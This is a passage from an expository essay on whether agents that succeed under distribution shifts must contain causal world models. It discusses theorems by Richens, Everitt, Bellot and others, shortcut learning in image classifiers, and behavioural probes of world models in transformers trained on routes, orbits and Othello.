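| 0.2 | 0.64–0.96 | 0.48–0.72 | Yes |

The ranges begin to overlap at δ = 1/7, or about 0.14. Above that, the observer can't rule out that X has no effect on Y. Richens and Everitt's procedure draws an arrow only when the ranges are separate, so it never draws a false one, though it can miss weak causes. So when the agent has any regret, an arrow in the recovered graph is good evidence of a causal relation, but a missing arrow shows at most that the direct effect is small.

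The error also grows as the observer works backwards from effect to cause. With regret up to 0.1 and X left alone, the estimate of 0.7 for P(Y = 1) becomes a range of 0.63 to 0.77. Even if the observer knew the values 0.8 and 0.6 exactly, P(X = 1) could then be anything from 0.15 to 0.85. An uncertainty of 0.07 about Y becomes an uncertainty of 0.35 about X because X changes the probability of Y by only 0.2. The guarantee that error grows in proportion to regret holds, but the constant of proportionality can be large, and it tends to be larger for causes that act weakly or through long chains.

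Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had a binary decision, two hidden binary variables, and an arrow between them whose direction was random. The simulated agent normally made the best decision, but it chose at random whenever the worse decision would have stayed within the regret bound. With the bound set at 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift, the procedure found the right causal structure in about 90% of environments. Guessing the direction at random would have been right in half. (In the guessing example with X left alone, that difference is 0.4, so the bound would be 0.12, just below the point where the ranges overlap.)

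Richens and Everitt calculated these simulated agents' decisions from the true environment and then added errors, so the agents had not learned anything. The result is encouraging about how well the extraction tolerates errors, but it doesn't show how often training produces agents robust enough for the extraction to work.

### Decisions that change the environment

Richens and Everitt suggest that researchers could extract causal models from machine-learning systems that control things people don't fully understand, such as fusion plasmas. However, their theorems cover only decisions that don't affect the environment, and a plasma controller changes the plasma. Richens and Everitt expected that a later proof could drop this restriction.

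Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) give such a proof in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. "Mediation" means that the decision affects the utility through the environment. Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), illustrates mediation with an agent that controls a lawn sprinkler. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler can wet the grass. The agent gains utility when the grass is wet and loses some whenever it uses the sprinkler, so its decision affects the utility both directly and through the grass.

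The workshop paper's procedure still looks for the mixture of interventions at which the agent's best decision changes, but it requires more prior knowledge. The observer must already know which variables the decision directly affects, what else causes those variables, and with what probabilities. In the sprinkler example, the observer must already know how rain and the sprinkler wet the grass, and learns how the month affects rain. This is a serious limitation, because what people most want to learn from a controller is usually how its actions affect the system.

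That version also requires the agent to be optimal, with zero regret, though Ceriscioli and Mohan were working on an extension to imperfect agents.

The procedure also applies to environments with several agents. The observer can recover the model from a single robust agent, then use the model to compute the best policies for all the others. The simplest version assumes that the other agents' policies stay fixed while the observer runs the interventions.

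For tasks with many steps, the procedure compares two consecutive steps, so it needs mechanisms that stay the same over time. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe a farm where irrigation moistens the soil in the dry season but makes no difference in the rainy season, when the soil is already saturated. An observer who compared two rainy days would conclude that irrigation has no effect on soil moisture.

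The procedure tries every combination of values of the variables it holds fixed, so its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Agents that pursue goals

*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and two colleagues, studies an agent in a fixed environment, without distribution shifts. The agent sees the environment's complete state. Each action moves the environment to a new state with a fixed *transition probability* P, which depends on the old state and the action. There are finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of all the transition probabilities.

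What varies is the goal. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its *depth* is the length of the longest sequence. The paper's example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. Let n be the greatest depth the agent can handle. Its failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem shows that the agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with

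|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition probability of 0.5, a goal depth of 51 and no failures, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. The bound rises to 0.14 with a failure rate of 0.5 and to 0.32 with a failure rate of 0.9. If the agent with a failure rate of 0.9 can handle goals of depth 501, the bound returns to 0.1. So even an agent that fails most of the time must have a policy that encodes an accurate model, provided that its failure rate is no higher on deep enough goals. In the paper's experiments, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth the agents had learned to handle.

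The proof uses the agent's choices between two incompatible ways of satisfying a goal. Suppose an agent will take the same action 50 times from the same state. It can aim for a certain outcome to occur either at most k times or more than k times, and its first move commits it to one of these aims. The observer raises k until the agent switches to the other aim. If it switches at around k = 25, the outcome's probability is about 0.5. Here k plays the same role as q in the guessing task.

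The recovered model can be inaccurate about rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01, again with a depth of 51 and no failures, the error can be almost 0.02, or almost twice the probability. The paper acknowledges that agents with limited goals need not learn such transitions. The recovered model would therefore give little reassurance to an observer who worries mainly about rare disasters.

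The recovered model also has less causal detail than a causal graph. It gives the effects of each action in each state, and an action is a kind of intervention. But if pressure and the barometer reading both change within a single step, the transition probabilities don't determine which change caused the other.

The paper also proves a negative result about agents that are optimal for every goal they must reach immediately after their first action, but have no competence at anything longer. The policy of such an agent gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities. The best guarantee is an error of at most 1, which any estimate of a probability satisfies. This is because the agent's choices show only which action is more likely to reach the goal. It picks the same action whether the two chances of success are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

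This is consistent with the guessing task. The agent there also made a single decision with an immediate score, but the observer could adjust the environment by known amounts. With long goals, the observer can adjust the number of repeated attempts instead. If the observer can adjust neither, perfect success shows only how the agent ranks its actions. So a good record supports beliefs about causal *quantities* only if the tests varied finely enough to measure them.

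### Does the premise already contain the conclusion?

The remaining objection, mentioned earlier, is that Richens and Everitt's theorem is circular because assuming success under every intervention already assumes a causal model. The strength of this objection depends on exactly what hidden assumption it attributes to the theorem.

Many interventions make sense only if one already knows part of the causal graph. For example, making Y depend on X would create a loop if Y already causes X. A theorem that relied on such interventions might therefore assume part of the causal graph it is meant to derive. Richens and Everitt avoid this by using local interventions, such as jamming a needle or reversing a dial, which people can carry out without knowing what causes what. Their theorem does assume that the environment has a causal structure and that interventions on each variable are possible, but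 these assumptions are about the environment, not the agent.

Or the theorem might assume that the agent learns by causal reasoning. Richens and Everitt make this criticism of a possible shortcut through transportability theory, which studies when causal knowledge carries over from one population or setting to another. That theory determines what causal knowledge a learner needs if all its assumptions are causal ones. To conclude from it that every robust agent needs a causal model would be "proof by assumption", since deep-learning systems also exploit assumptions of many other kinds. Their own theorem places no restriction on how the agent arrived at its policy. (Whether the agent then *has* the model that an observer can compute is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

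A third possibility, that success under all interventions just is knowledge of all their effects, seems wrong. The premise gives the observer one best policy for each shift, all for a single utility function, while a causal model gives the probability of every variable under every intervention. Richens and Everitt stress that the policies contain only part of the information in the causal model, yet determine the rest, at least for the causes of the utility. Deriving the rest takes a proof. In the guessing task, the observer worked out how often X occurs although the agent never reported a probability or made a guess about X.

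The charge therefore fails as an objection to the logic, but it is stronger as an objection about evidence. To establish that the agent has low regret when X is forced to 1 and Y is forced to 0 with some probability, an observer has to know the best possible score in that environment. They could run the intervention and record how each guess scores. But the average score for guessing 1 is the probability that Y is 1, so they would have measured the effect of X directly and would no longer need the agent. Without this check, the observer has to trust the agent under shifts that nobody has run. If they trust it because it seems to understand the causes, their argument for the premise is circular.

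An observer can avoid the circle by having some other reason for trust. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor deciding whether to prescribe pain relief to patients who may have either of two diseases. Nobody can observe the diseases directly, but treatments can remove them. After each such treatment, the doctor adapts to the new patients, possibly by trial and error. Researchers who know the doctor's priorities could then work out from the prescriptions how the two diseases are causally related. They could trust the result because trial and error works well for simple choices, whether or not the doctor knows anything about causes.

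This justifies belief in a causal model of the diseases. But it doesn't show that the doctor had learned that model beforehand, because the doctor found the best prescription afresh after every treatment. Richens and Everitt's claim about what agents must have learned concerns agents that adapt without retraining, and this reason for trust doesn't apply to those agents.

The proofs also use far fewer tests than the theorems cover. If the guessing agent switches only once as q rises, the observer can locate a switching point to within 0.01 by halving the interval seven times. The three switching points in the example would take about 21 questions. The proof of the 2025 theorem likewise uses only n of the possible goals. In a small environment, an observer therefore needs grounds to trust the agent in only a manageable number of cases. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so larger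 environments involve too many cases unless the observer already knows most of the graph.

One use of the theorem avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to observe success. Richens and Everitt point out that if low regret under all the shifts requires the right causal model, then no learning method can guarantee low regret from data that don't determine that model. For example, if a system learns to predict a label from a feature using examples from a single environment, those examples don't determine whether the label causes the feature or the feature causes the label without further assumptions. The system may still get the direction right by luck or through a built-in bias. Unlabelled examples from shifted environments could help, since a shift in the label changes the feature only if the label causes it. Without these additional examples or a defensible extra assumption,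 an observer has reason to doubt that the system will perform well under every shift in the label and the feature, however well it has scored so far.

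## Different causal models behind the same successful behaviour

Real tests cover only a few of the shifts needed to fully recover a causal model, and several causal models usually fit the results. These models can still give different predictions about what will happen next.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three layers. Layer 1 concerns what people observe, such as how common storms are on days with a low barometer reading. Layer 2 concerns interventions, such as how common storms would be if somebody forced the reading down. Layer 3 concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. An example is whether today's storm would have come if the pressure had been high.

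Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved the *causal hierarchy theorem* in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. For almost any causal model, there is another that gives all the same answers at a lower layer and a different answer to at least one question higher up. Even perfect knowledge of the lower layer therefore almost never answers every question in the layers above, so more data of the same kind can't help.

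As in Richens and Everitt's theorem, "almost" means that exceptions have probability zero. All of them are between layers 2 and 3. For example, if Y copies a coin flip X, anyone who knows how Y responds to interventions also knows what Y would have been had the coin landed the other way. There are no exceptions between layers 1 and 2, so correlation "never implies causation absent assumptions", as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) puts it.

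Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which half of all patients take a drug, half recover, and recovery is equally common with and without the drug. The drug may do nothing, but the data would be the same if a quarter of all patients would recover only with the drug and none of them took it. In that case, giving the drug to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to models with coarser variables, so describing the situation in broader categories doesn't avoid the problem. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) concludes that, in the worst case, training a system to predict observations need not make it competent about interventions.

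An agent that acts has an advantage over a pure observer because its decisions are interventions, so its record contains some layer 2 information. But the record may lack information about interventions on variables other than those decisions.

### Two models of the same patients

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) illustrate this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The outcome Y is 1 if good and 0 if bad, and it may depend on the patient's blood pressure Z, which is also 0 or 1. Patients belong to five equally common types, which nobody can observe. Each pair in the table gives the outcome under treatment 0, then under treatment 1.

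| Patient type | Z in training | Training, both models | Z fixed at 1, first model | Z fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | bad, good | bad, good | bad, good |
| 2 | 0 | bad, good | bad, bad | good, bad |
| 3 | 0 | good, bad | bad, good | good, bad |
| 4 | 1 | good, good | good, good | good, good |
| 5 | 0 | bad, bad | bad, good | good, bad |
| Share with good outcomes | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

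In training, the two models agree about every patient. The system is then used for people who take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. Patients of types 1 and 4 already had that blood pressure in training, so nothing changes for them. Types 2, 3 and 5 always had Z = 0 in training, so no amount of training data shows how they respond when Z is 1. The two models make different predictions for these patients and recommend opposite treatments.

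Suppose the first model is true and the agent has the second. In training, the agent correctly chooses treatment 1 and predicts every frequency accurately. No test on the original patients could expose the error in its model. Once the second drug arrives, the agent switches to treatment 0. Only 20% of patients then do well, when 80% could have, so its regret rises from 0 to 0.6.

### Grounding and predictability

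Bellot and colleagues call an agent *grounded* in an environment if its internal model gives the correct joint probabilities for all the variables under every decision the agent could take there. "Internal model" here means a causal model that tracks the agent's behaviour. They make no claim about what goes on inside the agent.

Grounding is a stronger assumption than good performance. An agent that knew only that treatment 1 was better would have zero regret in training without being grounded. The medical agent also knows how often each treatment works and how this varies with blood pressure, but that knowledge does not determine its decision after the change.

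Bellot and colleagues describe what an observer can still predict by considering every causal model that a grounded agent might have. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to its model. The agent is *weakly predictable* under a shift if at least one decision is suboptimal in all of these models, so that the observer can rule it out. It is *strongly predictable* if one decision is the best in all of them. With only two treatments, the two definitions are equivalent.

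The true model of the environment fits its own data, so it is always one of the candidates. If the observer can rule out a decision, the agent won't take it, and taking it really would have been a mistake.

### When an observer can rule out a decision

Take the simple case in which the shift fixes Z at a value z and the agent learns nothing about the individual patient before choosing. Bellot and colleagues' condition for ruling out a decision d* because d is better then reduces to

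P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) − [P_d*(Z = z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_d*(Z = z)] > 0,

where P_d and P_d* are the training probabilities under each decision. The first term is the lowest success rate that d could have after the shift. It counts only the cases that already had Z = z and went well, and assumes that all the others will go badly. The bracket is the highest success rate that d* could have, which assumes that all the others will go well.

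In the medical example, treatment 1 could succeed in 40% to 100% of cases after the shift, and treatment 0 in 20% to 80%. The observer can rule out a treatment only if its highest possible success rate is below the other treatment's lowest. Subtracting the highest rate from the other treatment's lowest gives 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 for treatment 0 and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for treatment 1. Both differences are negative, so the observer can rule out neither treatment. The training data do narrow the ranges, since without them both differences would be −1.

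When the condition fails for a pair of decisions, no method could determine from the same data which is better, because Bellot and colleagues can always construct two models that fit the data and rank the decisions in opposite ways. The second model in the table is as unfavourable to treatment 1 as the data allow, with treatment 1 at its minimum of 0.4 and treatment 0 at its maximum of 0.8.

The result depends heavily on how common Z = 1 was in training. Among patients with Z = 1, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. If those rates stay the same and p is the share of such patients in training, the figure for ruling out treatment 0 is 1.5p − 1, which is positive only if p is above 2/3. Even if treatment 1 always worked for these patients and treatment 0 never did, p would have to exceed 1/2. This requirement is hard to meet, because the shifts people worry about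 are often to conditions that were rare in training.

Imperfect agents are harder to predict. When Bellot and colleagues let the agent's probabilities differ slightly from the true ones, the two figures fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. They also consider an agent that pursues its own measure of health instead of the intended one. If at least 90% of the truly good outcomes are also good by that measure, the figures are −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing links the two measures, both figures are −1 and the training record is useless for predicting the agent's choice.

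### Shifts that nobody has fully described

So far the observer and the agent have known exactly what the shift does. Often people know only that something about a variable will change, as when a system moves to a hospital with different patients. Bellot and colleagues prove that in this case the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the training data.

The medical example shows why. An unspecified change in blood pressure could give every patient the opposite value of Z, so that types 1 and 4 now have Z = 0 and the rest have Z = 1. Nobody has observed these patients at their new blood pressure, so a model that fits the training data perfectly can predict that treatment 0 works for all of them and treatment 1 for none, or the reverse.

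Some information about the new environment helps. Suppose the agent will treat older patients, and both it and the observer know that 90% of them have Z = 1, compared with 40% in training. For patients with Z = 1, Bellot and colleagues' bounds are then −0.55 for ruling out treatment 0 and −1 for ruling out treatment 1. These bounds aren't always the best possible, so an agent may be predictable even when they are negative.

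### What an agent's model implies about harm and fairness

Bellot and colleagues also ask what we can infer from an agent's behaviour about how harmful or unfair its decisions are according to its own model. Under the definitions they mainly use, these are layer 3 questions.

A decision harms a patient, in this sense, if the patient would have done better under the alternative. Among the training patients with Z = 0, each treatment works for a third. Choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 harms none of them if both treatments work for the same third, and harms a third of them if the two thirds don't overlap. The thirds don't overlap in either model in the table (they are types 2 and 3), but another model could fit the same data with a single third who do well on either treatment. The success rates limit how much harm the agent's model can imply, but they don't determine the amount. A randomised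 trial wouldn't determine it either, because each patient gets only one of the treatments.

Fairness is even harder to infer from behaviour. A decision is *counterfactually fair* to members of a group if it would have turned out equally well for them had they belonged to another group. Suppose a decision goes well for 70% of a group. Depending on the agent's model, their success rate as members of the other group could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the difference from their actual rate could be anywhere from −70 to 30 percentage points. This range always includes zero and spans 100 points. An observer can therefore never conclude from behaviour that the decisions are unfair according to the agent's model, or that they are close to fair.

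Bellot and colleagues show that behaviour is more informative about *direct discrimination*, the effect of group membership when all other variables are held fixed. This is a layer 2 question. But the bounds they derive still always include zero, so behaviour alone can't establish that an agent's model implies any direct discrimination. (Anyone can still measure whether outcomes differ between groups.)

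### Narrowing the set of models

The most direct remedy is to observe the intervention in question. Researchers could fix Z at 1 in a random sample of patients and try both treatments. The success rates would be 0.2 and 0.8 if the first model is true, and 0.8 and 0.4 if the second is.

Partial experiments also help. Suppose the second drug will come with a new diet, but researchers have tested only the drug. The trial patients who happened to follow the diet show how the combination works for them, so only its effect on the other patients remains uncertain. Bellot and colleagues prove that bounds based on such data are at least as tight as those from the original environment alone.

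Assumptions about the causal graph can substitute for experiments. If nothing unobserved affects both blood pressure and the outcome, setting Z to 1 gives the same success rates as observing Z = 1. Under the second drug, the rates would then be 50% for treatment 0 and 100% for treatment 1, as they were for the training patients with Z = 1, so treatment 1 would be better.

This assumption is false in both models in the table, though, because the patient's type affects both variables. If the second model is true, the assumption leads to the wrong treatment. Nobody could detect the error from the training data, because a model that satisfies the assumption fits them equally well. Bellot and colleagues use a weaker version, in which the assumption holds only among patients who share some observed characteristic. This version tightens the bounds, but not always enough to settle the choice.

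Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't make causal inference impossible. Much of the field studies which questions researchers can answer once they assume part of the graph. But how well an answer is justified then depends partly on how well the assumption is justified. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* notes that support for the assumption sometimes comes from background or expert knowledge, which isn't part of the system's record of success.

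Testing a wider range of shifts helps if it includes cases where the two models lead to different choices. Suppose testers fix Z at 1 for a randomly chosen share q of patients, and the agent knows q but must choose a single treatment for everyone. An agent with the first model chooses treatment 1 at every q, while an agent with the second switches to treatment 0 once q exceeds 1/3. Testers who stopped at q = 0.3 would see the same choice from both agents. They could still tell which model was true by recording outcomes, because treatment 1 would succeed in 66% of cases under the first model and 54% under the second.

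The second model might seem contrived, and a sensible observer might give it little weight. Bellot and colleagues' bounds cover every model that fits the data, however implausible, which they acknowledge as a possible limitation. They contrast their approach with a 2024 paper by Bengio and others that gives each competing model a probability, which can make predictions much sharper. But if two models fit the data equally well, more data of that kind won't change their relative odds. An observer who thinks the first model is ten times as likely as the second must base that ratio on something other than the agent's success.

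### Disagreements that never matter

A more practical reply is that an observer needn't know which model is right if the difference never affects what anyone does. Bellot and colleagues partly share this attitude. They say they aim to understand what the possible models imply for decisions, not necessarily to describe the models. Strong predictability makes the idea exact by requiring that all the candidate models imply the same decision, even if they differ in many other ways.

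This can happen even in the medical example. If fewer than 1/3 of patients, chosen at random, get the second drug, and the agent must choose one treatment for everyone, both models recommend treatment 1. So does every other model that fits the training data, because the second model is the least favourable to treatment 1 of all those that fit. An observer is then justified in believing that treatment 1 is best for this population, but not in believing either model. The argument fails if doctors give the second drug mainly to certain types of patient, because the share of patients taking it no longer determines which treatment is best.

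The reply also holds when the intervention that would distinguish the models never occurs. If nobody ever takes the second drug, the agent with the wrong model will keep choosing the right treatment as long as the patient population stays the same. Success can undermine this condition, because people tend to use a system more widely once it has worked well.

If the intervention is rare, the average regret may be small. Suppose the first model is true, the agent has the second, and it can choose separately for the 10% of patients who take the drug. Its average regret is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, but all of the loss falls on those patients. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a bad outcome would harm them.

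Below the 1/3 threshold, the two models lead to the same choice of treatment, but their disagreement still matters to a researcher who wants to know whether the second drug itself is worth giving. The first model implies that the drug improves the results of treatment 1, while the second model implies that it worsens them.

Each version of this reply relies on some knowledge of how the system will be used. A hospital can safely give everyone treatment 1 without knowing which model is true if it knows that the second drug will go to a random fifth of its patients. But if it knows only that its patients' blood pressures will change in some way, it can't rule out either treatment.

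## Trained models that predict well from the wrong mechanism

Bellot and colleagues constructed their two medical models as theoretical examples to show what is consistent with the data. Ordinary training also produces models that score well while relying little on the causes of what they predict. Researchers have found several such models, with different faults that require different tests to detect.

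### Cows, camels and memorised exceptions

Suppose a network is trained to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows in its training data stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, with a few exceptions each way. According to Lopez-Paz, the network usually labels green photographs "cow" and beige ones "camel" and memorises the exceptions, so its training error is zero. On new photographs, it recognises cows on grass but mislabels cows on sand.

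*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) reduces this to a case simple enough for a proof. Each input has a core feature (the animal) that tracks the label, a spurious feature (the background), and random detail found only in that photograph. The background matches the label 90% of the time in training but only 50% in the test, and it is easier to learn than the animal.

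Without the random detail, the network learns the background first, but the exceptions still cause errors. It can remove those errors only by using the animal, so it generalises well. With the detail, it can memorise each exception instead. The training error again reaches zero, leaving no errors for the network to correct by using the animal. Bayat and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a linear classifier trained on enough such data gets every training example right and labels every new one by its background.

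A classifier that tells cows from camels by the background scores 100% on its training data, 90% on new photographs from the same source and 0% on cows on sand. It still predicts well under every shift that doesn't change the link between animal and background, such as a different pasture or twice as many camels.

A tester can find this fault without looking inside the network by sorting the photographs by animal and background and checking the lowest group score. Bayat and colleagues report this *worst-group accuracy* for several real datasets. On Waterbirds, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds and the background is usually a clue, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the figures were 95.6% and 47.2%. Their training method raised the worst-group figures to 88.1% and 90.5% but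 lowered both averages, so a tester who looked only at averages would have kept the ordinary models.

Sorting the test data works only if somebody has thought of the right feature to sort by. Bayat and colleagues mention networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays that relied on whether the patient was standing or lying down, which few testers would think to check.

A model's score can improve even as it relies more on a shortcut. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) trained a detector on images in which a vehicle's colour helped predict whether it was a bus or a truck. When the strength of this colour bias rose from 0.75 to 0.9, the detector's accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, but its score for trucks on an unbiased test set fell by 21%.

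### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut intact

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark of seven datasets that tests whether models cope with new environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no special method that systematically beat ordinary training. Perhaps shortcuts rarely do harm in practice, or perhaps such benchmarks rarely include shifts that make them fail.

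Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue for the second explanation. They claim that in many widely used benchmarks, the spurious correlations do not shift enough to matter. The sign of this is "accuracy on the line", meaning that the models that do best in the training environment also do best in the new one. Under the conditions they derive for a proper test of reliance on shortcuts, this strong correlation between accuracy in the two environments should disappear.

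A model that uses a shortcut can still outperform a causal one after the test data shift, just as the predictor that used the river gauge beat the causal one while the gauge's slips were small. Suppose the background matches the animal in 90% of the training photographs and 85% of the test photographs. A classifier that uses only the background then beats one that uses only the animal's shape and is right 80% of the time in any set of photographs. The shape classifier does better only if the background matches the animal in fewer than 80% of the test photographs.

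Adding more environments doesn't help if they all shift the same way. On the coloured digits described earlier, *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) found that standard methods did well where colour usually matched the class and badly where it usually didn't. Adding an environment with a weaker correlation in the usual direction left a wide gap between the worst and the typical accuracy, while adding one that reversed the correlation made the gap much smaller.

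*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) similarly distinguishes benchmarks with simple spurious signals that shift strongly, such as the coloured digits, CelebA and Waterbirds, from DomainBed-style data, where the shifts are subtle. Its experiments on coloured digits also suggest that more data can reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut. With 500 training examples, ordinary training reached 69% accuracy in the new environment, compared with 82% for a comparison model that used grey digits. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 90% and 93%.

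Averages can hide a failure even when the benchmark contains it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test sets of popular benchmarks for subsets in which better accuracy in the original environment predicts worse accuracy in the new one. They found such subsets, some of which contained more than half of the test set. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models for reading chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second, though their average there was high. (A search of this kind could turn up some subsets by chance. That the examples in each subset have something recognisable in common makes this less likely.)

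Circularity is a risk here too. If researchers reject a benchmark whenever accurate models stay accurate on it, no benchmark could ever show that shortcuts are harmless. They avoid this problem if they judge a benchmark by how its correlations shift and treat accuracy on the line only as a warning sign. A benchmark made of real hospitals may correctly show that a shortcut will be harmless at those hospitals, but it can't show whether the model uses one.

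### Directions without a reliable map

A model can also score well by learning many narrow rules instead of a general one. Lopez-Paz gives the example of a network that has learned to add three-digit binary numbers. There are only 64 such sums, so the network may have memorized them all without learning to carry, in which case it would fail on four-digit sums.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of fault in networks that give directions. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn records of rides through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. Each network predicts the next turn given the starting point, the destination and the turns so far. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal.

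A high rate of legal moves is weaker evidence of a learned map than it seems. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues' own tests compare longer continuations of routes. To pass, a network must allow the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection, and must allow at least one different continuation after routes that end at different intersections. The networks did badly on these tests. The street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' routes had streets at impossible angles and flyovers above other streets.

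The networks also performed badly on detours, which are interventions on single turns. Replacing 1% of the turns chosen by the network trained on shortest routes with random legal turns cut its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. A network trained on random walks did much better, probably because its training data already included indirect routes. The wider behavioural test therefore exposed a problem that a long run of ordinary rides would have missed.

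Exactly what it exposed is less clear. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines the internal states of the random-walk network and reports that they contain a highly accurate map of Manhattan. It attributes the network's illegal turns to failures to track its position on that map. The network's position signal drops most sharply at least 60 moves into a ride with at least 20 still to go. Such states made up 0.1% of those in ordinary rides and 5.4% of those in the rides used to reconstruct the map. When forced to take its lowest-ranked legal turn three-quarters of the time, the network made an illegal turn on 25.6% of rides.

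Beckmann and colleagues also inspected 146 pairs of routes that ended at a shared intersection. The network had located the intersection correctly in every pair, including 94 that failed the test of matching continuations. So a network that uses an accurate map badly can fail in the same way as one with an inaccurate map, and the original tests didn't distinguish the two. But the main analysis concerns the network that handled detours best. The one that failed when 1% of turns were random may have had a worse map.

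### Accurate orbits and incoherent forces

Planetary orbits offer a cleaner test, because physicists know the law behind them. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to the product of the masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned this force law.

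A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next positions of stars and planets from 10 million simulated solar systems, with positions recorded at regular intervals. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² (the share of variation they account for) above 0.9999. Its squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 1/6,000 that of a rule that repeats the last position.

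Vafa and colleagues then applied an *inductive bias probe*. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate from a few examples in one way and not another. If a network has learned a particular world model, it should extrapolate new tasks in terms of that model's state. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The probe works like this:

1. Generate many small datasets whose answers depend only on the state. Vafa and colleagues made 100, each with 100 examples, in which the answer was a different weighted sum of the state's components.
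2. Train a separate copy of the network a little further on each dataset.
3. Record every copy's predictions for the same set of new inputs.
4. Compare pairs of inputs across all the copies. Inputs in similar states should receive similar predictions, and inputs in different states should often receive different ones.
5. Compare the results with those of an "oracle", a simple learner that is given the true state.

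The probe checks only whether the network makes similar predictions for inputs that share a state. It doesn't score the predictions as right or wrong, because many functions fit 100 examples. The orbit network did poorly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the network further to predict the force itself, and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits, to summarise its predictions. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies.

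| Sample | Formula recovered from the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| True law | F ∝ m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. The same procedure recovered the true law in all five samples when the predictions came from the oracle.

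Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that it has no correct law. According to their appendix, each galaxy is a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, so the five draws shouldn't obey five different laws. More likely, the force predictions follow no simple formula, and the search fits a different one to each draw. The oracle control shows that the search is stable when there is a law to find, but it doesn't test the case where there is none.

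The patchwork diagnosis has better support in the board game Othello. A transformer trained on records of games chose a legal move 99.9% of the time. In the probe, it was worse at distinguishing boards that allow the same next moves than boards that allow different ones. When Vafa and colleagues trained another type of network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. It had recovered about as much of the board state as its original task required. The transformer's original training still helped with a new task. After further training to predict which player had more tiles, it was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for a transformer trained on that task from scratch.

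In the main orbit experiment, the network's accurate predictions were not success under distribution shift in the strict sense, because its training and test systems came from the same simulator. Retraining the network on a different task exposed the wrong mechanism, which testing on more orbits of the same kind would not have done. The probe uses only the network's outputs, so it did not require inspecting the network's internals.

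Larger models did little better in a small follow-up. Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's full path and the force at 10 of its 450 points, then asked them to predict the remaining values. They told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although dividing a constant by the squared distance would have given the correct value at every point. Newer models may well do better.

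### Kepler's description and Newton's

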